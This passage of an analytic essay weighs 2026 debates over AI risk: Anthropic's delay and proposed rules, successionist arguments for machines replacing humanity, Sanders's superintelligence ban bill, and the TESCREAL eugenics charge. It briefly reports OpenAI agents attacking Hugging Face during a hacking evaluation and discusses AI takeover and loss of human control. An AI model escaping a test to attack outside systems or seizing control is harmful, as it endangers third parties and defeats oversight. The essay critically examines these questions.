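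The concern that regulation would favour established companies deserves more attention than the accusation of bad faith. A rich company could afford testing, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait more easily than a small one trying to catch up. Amodei would limit the rules to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms but not a new challenger. Rules can favour established companies and still reduce the danger, so legislators would have to compare the two effects.

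Some of Anthropic's critics want it to do much more. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti also quotes, accepts that its employees are sincere but thinks a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that his January essay called for transparency first and binding rules later, even though he expected powerful AI within a year or two. California's modest transparency law had come almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, since he now asks for binding rules.

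### What commercial pressure does to the evidence

Anthropic went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that every major warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) made a similar point in June, when the company called for a slowdown days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering.

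The coincidences prove little. Anthropic launched models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any date would have fallen near one or the other, and Tech Trenches admits that it can't show that anybody timed the warnings. The 15.9 per cent rise in the share price on the day of the essay also proves little, because funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day.

More seriously, outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and a commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for the next stage anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. At that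 point the company said it was delaying to protect the model's weights from theft, and the essay added alignment as a reason.

Companies also decide what independent evaluators may reveal. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. This ordinary commercial motive would limit the evidence even if everyone involved were honest.

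Employees' warnings are less open to this suspicion, since employees who own shares lose money if they damage the company. In September NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, had left before his equity vested. Giving up that money shows that he was sincere, though not that he was right. The current employees who spoke to Mills were anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they are or how many colleagues disagree.

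### What adequate weight would look like

A company that gave the danger enough weight would publish in advance which test results would make it stop, and make that list difficult for itself to change later. Anthropic came closest to this with its 2023 policy but has since moved away from it. Anthropic can also decide for itself which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Amodei has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that applies to his own company's promises.

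It would also ask legislators in private for what it recommends in public. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only by persuading a judge that there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars of damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. The public position is now considerably stronger than the draft, so the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence than either.

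Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is about a ninth of the shorter period and affects only one company. Four successive 90-day waits under the law he proposes would add up to nearly a year, but he can't pass that law himself.

By that standard Anthropic has acted on the danger but has not yet done enough. The race argument may excuse it for not stopping alone for a year, but not for vague conditions for stopping or restricted access for evaluators, because a company could fix both without falling far behind. Companies that reject a common slowdown have a harder case to make if they accept Amodei's view of the danger. If they think the danger is much smaller, they disagree with him about the facts, and they should explain why the incidents of 2026 don't worry them more.

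## The view that machines should replace humanity

Amodei and most of his critics agree that human extinction would be a catastrophe. Successionists, who would accept or welcome machines replacing humanity, could agree with all of Amodei's forecasts and still see little to prevent. The dispute with them is mainly about values, but their arguments also depend on factual claims, such as the claim that machines can be conscious.

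### Replacement, merger, loss of control and coexistence

Successionism is the view that humanity should die out and machines should take over. People often confuse it with three milder positions. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind", which Torres (2025) describes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Replacement could happen without violence, for example if people stopped having children. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as a successionist who explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying people.

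Merger means that people join with machines, through brain implants or by uploading their minds. Its supporters see it as a way for people to survive. Uploading would let a person survive only if the uploaded mind were the same person.

People might also survive but lose control of their future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that this would happen if people let AIs set humanity's goals, even willingly. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, has such an ending. As Torres (2026) summarises it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, people hand all power to AIs they consider virtuous.

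Under coexistence, people and AIs live alongside each other and neither rules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended something like this at a conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said people should treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves. He thought humans and AIs could have different goals and still cooperate, as people do with each other. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Coexistence could turn into loss of control if the machines owned more of the economy every year, but someone can welcome coexistence without wanting humans to lose control.

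### Moravec's descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early case for replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, so that human culture could continue without human biology. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like elderly parents, "silently fade away". Moravec thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps including the workings of individual minds.

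In a later book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec admitted that the transition could be brutal. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Bill Joy quoted this passage in *Wired* as one of his reasons for alarm. Moravec hoped that taxes and laws would give people a comfortable retirement first, but he still thought humans should eventually give way to machines.

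Replacing humanity with machines would be a good outcome only if what matters about humanity is its culture or the pattern of its minds, rather than the people themselves. The machines must also be able to have good lives. Parents make sacrifices for children who can enjoy the result, but if the machines felt nothing, nobody would benefit from humanity's sacrifice.

The comparison with children also overlooks that parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec's machines would themselves make people unable to afford to live. The machines would replace human children as well as their parents.

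### Sutton's case for accepting succession

Sutton has gone further than coexistence. Interviewed in 2025 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can make humanity act on a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so there will be superintelligence.
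4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass either to AIs or to AI-augmented people, so even by his account humanity's descendants might keep it.

Two of the steps are doubtful. Countries with no common government have banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so the first step doesn't show that they couldn't restrict AI. The last step doesn't always hold, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive who debated Sutton in 2023, said there were virtually no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems too reassuring, because people have wiped out many other species, often without meaning to.

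Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, so Sutton needs a separate argument that people should welcome it. He asks his audience to take the point of view of the universe, in which the arrival of designed intelligence is one of four great stages. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand their creations and can change them. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says that people should embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that it feels to him like a choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them.

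This argument works only if intelligence is valuable in itself or the AIs would have lives worth celebrating. In the part of the interview about succession, Sutton praises the machines' intelligence but never says whether they would feel anything. Appealing to the universe doesn't establish either claim, because as far as anyone knows the universe has no preferences, and whoever imagines its point of view has to supply them.

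Patel objected that being related to our successors isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and he would not want to hand them the future. He thought people should at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that any change should be voluntary.

It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, since people who object to it cannot refuse if nobody can stop it. Sutton accepts that consent matters but opposes collective rules, which are the obvious way for people to withhold consent. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in which he criticised calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals.

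### The charge of species bias

Some successionists say that preferring humans to machines is prejudice. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. The word comes from the debate over the treatment of animals, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer rather than its species.

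If Singer is right about equal consideration and machines can be conscious, their interests should count as much as similar human interests. That is no more a reason for machines to replace people than rejecting racism is a reason for one race to replace another, because equal consideration protects humans too.

To argue from equality to replacement, a successionist must also assume that only total welfare matters and that new lives can make up for lost ones. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared with AI, calls the result the "temptation of replacement". Human lives are fragile and take many resources to sustain, so the resources that support one person might support many contented digital minds.

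A billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 100 billion. If the same resources could support 300 billion digital minds with a welfare of 1 each, the total would be 300 billion, so on this view the digital minds should replace the people. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. *Eigenism* avoids it by denying that we must judge populations from an impartial standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular.

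A utilitarian can also oppose replacement without giving up impartiality. If she thinks the digital minds have only a one-in-five chance of being conscious, their expected total falls to 60 billion, and she should keep the humans. A successionist could restore the case for replacement by assuming many more minds, but it would then rest mostly on a made-up number. Machines that could live in space would also add almost nothing to their total by taking Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

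A successionist who sincerely accepts human extinction isn't underweighting that danger, but he could underweight the chance that humanity's successors will feel nothing or will suffer. Either would be a disaster by his own standard, and one that would be very hard to correct once humans were extinct. Amodei, whose company builds AI systems, says that nobody knows whether they are conscious. Anyone who wants worthy successors therefore has good reason to go slowly.

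### Altman and the merge

Succession became a political issue because of remarks by people who run or finance technology companies. The earliest that politicians still quote is from *The Merge*, an essay Sam Altman published in 2017 as a leader of OpenAI. He wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He guessed that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary branch, or work out how to merge with it successfully. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

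In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres argues that even the best outcome Altman envisions would be human extinction, because merging with machines means becoming digital, and digital people would be a different species. Some evidence suggests that Altman had this in mind. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud and that he would love it. He later signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for this purpose. The Nation (2026) similarly concludes that Altman doesn't expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

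The essay supports a milder reading. Altman says a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun by 2017 with phones and social media. He wants humanity to avoid fading into an evolutionary branch. He hopes for "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being, and calls for worldwide coordination.

Altman told *The New Yorker* that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was talking about a world in which no merge happens, and he didn't say what would happen to people who opted out of one. Torres, however, writes that according to Altman those people would be enslaved.

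A fairer complaint is that Altman was fatalistic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* observes that he describes the near future in terms of fate. He wrote that the process probably could not be stopped, and he was helping to build the technology that he said left people with only two options. If the process could be stopped, people also had a third option, which was to remain as they were.

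Some people support merging with machines so that humans stay in charge. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses doubt that people can keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge more closely with machines. This view may be mistaken, but it is nearly the opposite of wanting machines to replace humanity.

### Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. Douthat said some people in AI wanted to create a successor species or merge mind and machine, and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Comment's *Awake O Sleeper* reproduces the twenty seconds that followed. Thiel hesitated, said there were many questions implicit in this, and answered "Yes" only when Douthat asked again whether humanity should survive.

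Critics thought Thiel couldn't easily say that humanity should survive. But the question was ambiguous for a transhumanist, who may want people to survive and also to change so much that others would no longer call them human. Thiel then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, which fits this reading. He also rejected uploading, telling Douthat, "I'd rather have my body."

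Torres, who is highly critical of Thiel, draws the same distinction. Torres finds no sign that Thiel wants separate AIs to replace humanity, but thinks Thiel wants a radically transformed, immortal species with biological bodies. Thiel's hesitation is therefore weak evidence of successionism, though it suggests he doesn't see the survival of present-day humanity as a simple matter.

### Musk's biological bootloader

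Musk used the bootloader metaphor before Altman did, at first as a warning. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces it to August 2014, when Musk said he hoped that people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but called this "increasingly probable". In April 2025 he repeated that it increasingly appeared to be true, without saying that he hoped otherwise.

On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote in reply to a supporter that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres, many people took him to mean that superintelligence should replace humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to be describing a successor species.

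Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) read Musk's post alongside his plans for Terafab, a huge chip factory in Texas whose website refers to becoming a galactic civilisation. The magazine concluded that he saw humanity's purpose as building an AI that would trample it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported instead that he had reworded an old warning and was still concerned about safety.

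Musk's wording fits either view. He called the outcome a success, which is hard to reconcile with seeing it purely as a danger. But he didn't say that people would have to die out. A bootloader stays on the computer after it has run, and superintelligence could spread to other stars while people remained on Earth. He would then be accepting that humanity no longer mattered much to the future, which is closer to loss of control than to replacement.

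The other evidence about Musk's views is mixed. In thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz concluded from an interview earlier that year that Musk no longer seemed very worried about human survival, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. If that is right, Musk at least holds the premise about value that a successionist needs. But he founded Neuralink to develop brain implants, with the long-term aim of a symbiosis between people and AI, which would have little point if he expected people to be gone. Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* argues that his colonies would have to be for posthumans because Mars would kill biological people. That may be true, but it is stronger evidence of a flaw in the plan than of what Musk intends.

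Elon Musk's statements are unreliable evidence of what he believes. Mowshowitz thinks Musk often says things he must know to be false, and Mother Jones reports that Tesla's lawyers have described his exaggerations as "corporate puffery". One sentence on social media does not establish that he wants humanity to end. But he controls an AI company and is the world's richest man, so people can reasonably ask him to say clearly that he doesn't.

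### Torres on pro-extinctionism

Torres defines pro-extinctionism as the claim that humanity should go extinct by being replaced with some form of posthuman. These posthumans could be separate AIs or digital versions of people, so the definition covers some kinds of merger as well as successionism.

Torres includes uploading because an uploaded mind might not be the same person as the original. Software can be copied, so two copies of one mind could be in France and China at the same time. If each copy were the original person, destroying one would leave that person both alive and dead, which is contradictory. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci therefore calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Moravec would reply that a person is a pattern, and that the pattern survives in every copy. Philosophers haven't settled the question, and it isn't obvious that any experiment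 could, because a copy would remember being the original on either view. If uploading doesn't preserve the person, a society that uploaded everyone would kill its whole population without realizing it.

The label "pro-extinctionist" fits less well when Torres applies it to people who want to make superintelligence safe. In October 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued in an open letter that researchers should have the time and resources to solve alignment. He thought banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave people in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres counts both him and Yudkowsky as pro-extinctionists, on the grounds that they want a posthuman future eventually.

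But by Torres's own account, the superintelligence in this future would transform only "those who want to be transformed". Humanity would go extinct only if everyone chose to change or those who didn't eventually died out. A critic can still object that the unchanged would have little say in a world run by AIs, but that is an objection to losing control rather than to extinction. Using one word for both Alexander's hope and a plan to get rid of people makes it harder to tell which one someone supports.

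Torres's better objection is a practical one, that advocates of handing power to AIs have thought too little about how people would react. Torres says almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over, so an attempt to put it in power might lead to war. Torres doesn't cite a survey of what people want, but the advocates would need evidence of consent, and they don't seem to have any.

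### Sanders and the bill to ban superintelligence

In October 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, brought this charge to a much larger audience in an article for *The Atlantic*. He opened by asking whether humans should remain masters of the Earth or be replaced as its dominant species, RBC-Ukraine reports. According to InternetUA's *Сенатор США звинуватив технологічних мільярдерів у планах замінити людство* (2026), he cited Altman's essay, Thiel's hesitation and Musk's post, and traced all three to transhumanism. He called it a once-marginal ideology that now guides some of the most powerful people in the world.

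Sanders also cited Amodei for saying that AI models might be conscious, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, for trying to persuade religious leaders of the same thing. If AIs can be conscious, people may have obligations to them. That bears on how the two should live together, but it is not an argument for replacing humanity. Of Sanders's examples, only Musk's post comes close to endorsing replacement, and its meaning is disputed.

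Sanders was right that most people have had no say. He cited polls in which 74 per cent of Americans distrusted the heads of AI companies and 73 per cent feared that AI could threaten human survival. The article supports a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced on 23 September, nearly two weeks before Musk's post. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the idea on 3 September, arguing that it was irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders admitted to losing control.

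Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a ban in other countries. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

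The bill applies regardless of the builder's motive, so the case for it doesn't depend on Sanders's reading of Altman or Thiel. A company that wanted to serve humanity could still lose control of a superintelligence. But the bill's definition of superintelligence may cause trouble, because a system could exceed people in most domains without being able to disempower them. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a domain.

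The permanent ban also goes beyond safety. Someone who wants a long pause to solve alignment could support the rest of the bill but object, as Alexander does, to giving up superintelligence forever. Transhumanists who mainly want longer and healthier lives would lose less, since the bill doesn't ban medicine or brain implants. But they might have to wait longer for cures that a superintelligence could have found.

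The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that "we will only encourage superintelligence". But several people who work on AI endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

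### How common successionism is

Scholz's endorsement shows why it is a mistake to treat everyone who expects superintelligence as a successionist. Many people who take superintelligence most seriously work to prevent it or to keep it under human control. Torres would answer that some of them object only to a bad successor and would welcome a good one. That is true, but even they oppose any replacement that people haven't chosen.

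Many transhumanists have a more personal reason to reject replacement. The enthusiasts Wood criticised want AI to cure ageing before they or people they love die, and replacing humanity would prevent that. An advocate who shares the Transhumanist Declaration's concern for everyone now alive also can't accept their deaths for the sake of more capable machines.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many AI researchers or executives are successionists. Mother Jones calls successionism "a growing movement", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that such ideas have gradually gained momentum, but neither gives figures. Torres calls the creation of separate successor AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley and cites Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer. Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some of them consider it unethical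 to have human babies. He is well placed to hear such talk, but he may remember shocking conversations better than ordinary ones.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence would solve threats to humanity's existence and four who argued that AI would carry life that began on Earth beyond the planet. The first argument is that AI would protect humanity, which is the opposite of wanting AI to replace it. These counts don't measure how many people in the field agree with either argument.

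A survey could ask AI researchers whether they would object to human extinction if the machines that followed had good lives. It would need separate questions about merger and coexistence to avoid repeating the confusion in the public debate. Even a few successionists could matter if they ran AI companies, so the survey should include executives, although they have more reason than most to give a reassuring answer.

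## The charge that these movements carry on eugenics

Torres, who calls many transhumanists pro-extinctionists, also accuses them of carrying on eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. Timnit Gebru and Torres set out this charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the online journal *First Monday* published in 2024. They make four claims about the seven movements in their acronym:

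1. The movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics.
2. They share its discriminatory attitudes.
3. They drive the race to build AGI.
4. That race harms people now.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, if companies were racing to build AGI purely for profit, the race could do the same harm without any influence from eugenics.

### Two waves of eugenics

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics meant encouraging people with desirable traits to have more children, and negative eugenics meant preventing people whom eugenicists considered unfit from having any. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and then began murdering disabled patients.

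In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within one generation instead of breeding them over many. Gebru and Torres regard the seven movements as examples of the second wave, and they doubt its supporters' assurances that it has nothing to do with the first.

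### Ancestors

Julian Huxley is the clearest link between eugenics and transhumanism. According to Globaia's notes on the paper, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, just after his essay on transhumanism appeared. He therefore supported eugenics and transhumanism at the same time, well after the Nazis had shown where eugenics could lead.

The link from Huxley to the present movement is weaker, because More coined the word independently, though he could have absorbed similar ideas from other writers. Gebru and Torres connect the remaining movements to eugenics through transhumanism and through people who belong to several of the movements. Their argument is strong for extropianism, which is a kind of transhumanism, but weak for the part of effective altruism that pays for malaria nets, because that part owes much more to Peter Singer's argument that rich people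 should help the distant poor.

Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces transhumanism much further back. In Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* (1626), scientists work to prolong life, restore youth and make new species. Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin thought that people would eventually conquer disease and death. In 1769 Denis Diderot imagined brains that could be taken apart and reassembled, human-animal hybrids, and machines with minds. Hughes thinks such writers gave a scientific form to much older religious hopes for a new society and a new body, such as a Buddhist prophecy of a coming kingdom where people live for 80,000 years.

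Since these ideas are older than eugenics, eugenics can't be their source. Hughes does discuss eugenics, which he calls the most influential movement of its period that hoped to perfect society through biology. But he says present-day transhumanists feel closer to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the authoritarianism of eugenics and predicted in 1923 that people would one day choose their own genetic traits. Hughes headed the IEET when he wrote this, so he had a reason to prefer Haldane and Diderot as ancestors. Gebru and Torres, as critics of transhumanism, have a reason to prefer Galton. Both accounts can be true, because a movement can have many ancestors.

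### What ancestry can show

Galton also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to test whether vaccines work. Nobody thinks this makes vaccine trials eugenic. Huxley helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and this doesn't count against wildlife conservation either.

A critic who objects to transhumanism because of its ancestry in eugenics needs further evidence, and her argument will depend mostly on that evidence. She could show that transhumanists have inherited a particular false belief, such as the belief that clever people matter more. She could show that they hold their views only because of tradition and would drop them if they looked at the evidence. Or she could show that they are reviving a practice that did harm before, and that nothing now prevents the same harm.

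Likewise, the singularity's resemblance to religion, which Gebru and Torres also count against these movements, doesn't make forecasts of it false. Hughes finds a "Left Behind" expectation among believers in the singularity, most of whom assume that they will be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence. Many of them angrily reject the comparison with religion, saying that they rely on evidence and that the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do.

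However, the resemblance suggests how believers might come to underweight a danger. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, upheaval is a necessary step toward paradise in stories about AI, as it is in many Jewish and Christian stories. Someone who sees a disaster as a stage in the plan has less reason to prevent it. Huxley came close to this view when he wrote that the process would begin unpleasantly and end well.

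### Attitudes to intelligence

Jaiswal reports three kinds of evidence for the claim about attitudes: offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray's work, and a preoccupation with IQ. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which discussed genetic explanations for differences in IQ between races, and his critics call his work scientific racism.

The most notorious statement is in a 1996 email that Nick Bostrom, then 23, sent to the extropians' mailing list. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he apologised and repudiated the email, although critics complained that he avoided saying whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

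This is good evidence of what a founder of the movement once wrote and what the mailing list's members might read there. It is weaker evidence that such attitudes are "pervasive", as Gebru and Torres claim, because anyone who searches decades of a large group's messages for offensive ones will find some. To show that an attitude is common, researchers would need to survey members and compare them with similar people outside the movement.

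The preoccupation with IQ is harder to interpret. Most geneticists accept that people differ in intelligence partly because of their genes. Eugenicists typically also believed that races differ in intelligence for genetic reasons, that clever people matter more, and that clever people should have more of the children, none of which follows. A transhumanist may think only that intelligence is useful, as health is, and Bostrom defended the full moral status of disabled and unenhanced people in his 2005 paper on dignity. But a community that talks constantly about intelligence can easily go from valuing it to ranking people by it, and parents can now act on such rankings because some companies rank embryos for IQ.

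### Coercion and choice

Transhumanists usually answer the charge by distinguishing between what states force on people and what parents choose. Eugenicists relied on compulsory sterilisation and, at worst, murder. Hughes says that almost all transhumanists strongly support reproductive freedom, and that they regard breeding for better traits as a foolish distraction from genetic therapies that could give those traits to everyone.

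The distinction between coercion and choice matters because coercion did most of the harm. But eugenics did not always involve coercion. In the 1920s American eugenicists held "Fitter Families" contests at state fairs, where families volunteered to be examined and could win medals. In 1984 Singapore gave the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions, and offered poorer, less educated women S$10,000 to be sterilised after one or two children. Nobody had to accept the money, but few people would call the policy harmless.

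Critics of the distinction argue that parents' choices can produce some of the same results. In *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990), the sociologist Troy Duster warned that genetic screening and treatment could bring eugenics back without a eugenic law. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2011 that the new eugenics is closer to the old than its defenders admit. One of his targets was Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best expected life. A child's prospects depend partly on other people's prejudices, so parents who followed the principle might have to select for the traits those people preferred.

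Savulescu can reply that he proposes a moral reason, not a law, and that parents may decide against it. That difference is important, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's point, because many parents freely following the same advice could still reduce the number of people with a disability or an unpopular trait. Whether that would be a harm depends partly on how the remaining people were treated. Critics who make the charge of eugenics are right about this danger, but it comes from social pressure today and doesn't depend on any historical link to Galton.

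### Whether belief drives the race

Gebru and Torres support their claim about AGI with primary sources, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They name billionaires who belong to these movements or share their hopes, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the investor Marc Andreessen. They say such people have together put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold the movements' beliefs and may not know how close they are to them.

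There is good evidence that belief helped start the race. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. Tallinn funds research on existential risk, but he also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. People who feared the technology therefore helped pay for it, sometimes because they wanted careful people to build it first.

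It is less clear that belief keeps the race going. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial explanation. Interest in AGI revived in the 2010s when companies such as OpenAI took up the term, first as shorthand for machines that would rival human intelligence and later as a central part of their marketing. When Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public in November 2026, most of the buyers had presumably never heard of extropianism and wanted a return on their money.

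The claim is more convincing as an account of how the race began than of what would have to change to slow it. Companies might have started building these systems years later if nobody had believed in the singularity in 2010, but they would still have products to sell and rivals to beat if everyone stopped believing in it now.

### One label for opponents

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that the acronym groups together people who want opposite things, such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, and wants research to stop indefinitely. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Wood's complaint that the acronym spreads blame applies here, since grouping them together would make someone who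 wants a ban share the blame for other people's recklessness.

Brennan concedes that the label has some basis. The two men share assumptions that most people don't: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both accept elections and free speech. But Brennan argues that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as a creed that everyone in it accepts. Effective altruists, for example, can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

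Torres replies in Truthdig that the people who want to speed up AI and those who fear it have common origins. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, maintains about the paper, Torres calls the futures that accelerationists and effective altruists imagine "more or less identical". In the paper, Gebru and Torres make a claim about ideologies and say it doesn't apply to everyone associated with them.

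This is a fair answer for someone who objects to the imagined future, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hope that posthumans will exist one day. It doesn't help with the question of whether advocates underweight the dangers, because the two men disagree completely about how dangerous it is to get there. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development and Andreessen wants to accelerate it, so any single verdict on how "TESCREALists" weigh risk would average two opposing views.

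Brennan also directs the charge at Torres, who has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Taking this literally, Brennan answers that for most of history half of all children died before they were 15, and that premature babies and many disabled people depend on technology to survive. Brennan allows that Torres may have put the point more strongly than intended. If Torres did mean it literally, then Torres too is underweighting a danger, that of doing without technologies people need.

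### Harm in the present

The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the paper's abstract, in which Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test one with no defined purpose. For example, a company can check whether a program reads X-rays accurately, but it can't check every use of a system meant to do any task. Gebru and Torres add that such systems need enormous amounts of energy, and that companies train them on more data than they can document or understand. They argue that the resulting harms fall mostly on marginalised people.

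The incidents of 2026 give the argument about testing some support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking ability, so the test did not contain them. But the claim that such systems cannot be tested is too strong. Engineers also test computers and operating systems, which have no single purpose, by checking the parts and the most common uses. They miss more faults than they would in a simpler product, which is a reason for caution and for limiting what the system may do.

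Systems with a narrow purpose do harm too. In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Building well-defined systems, as Gebru and Torres recommend, would make such faults easier to find, but someone would still have to test for them.

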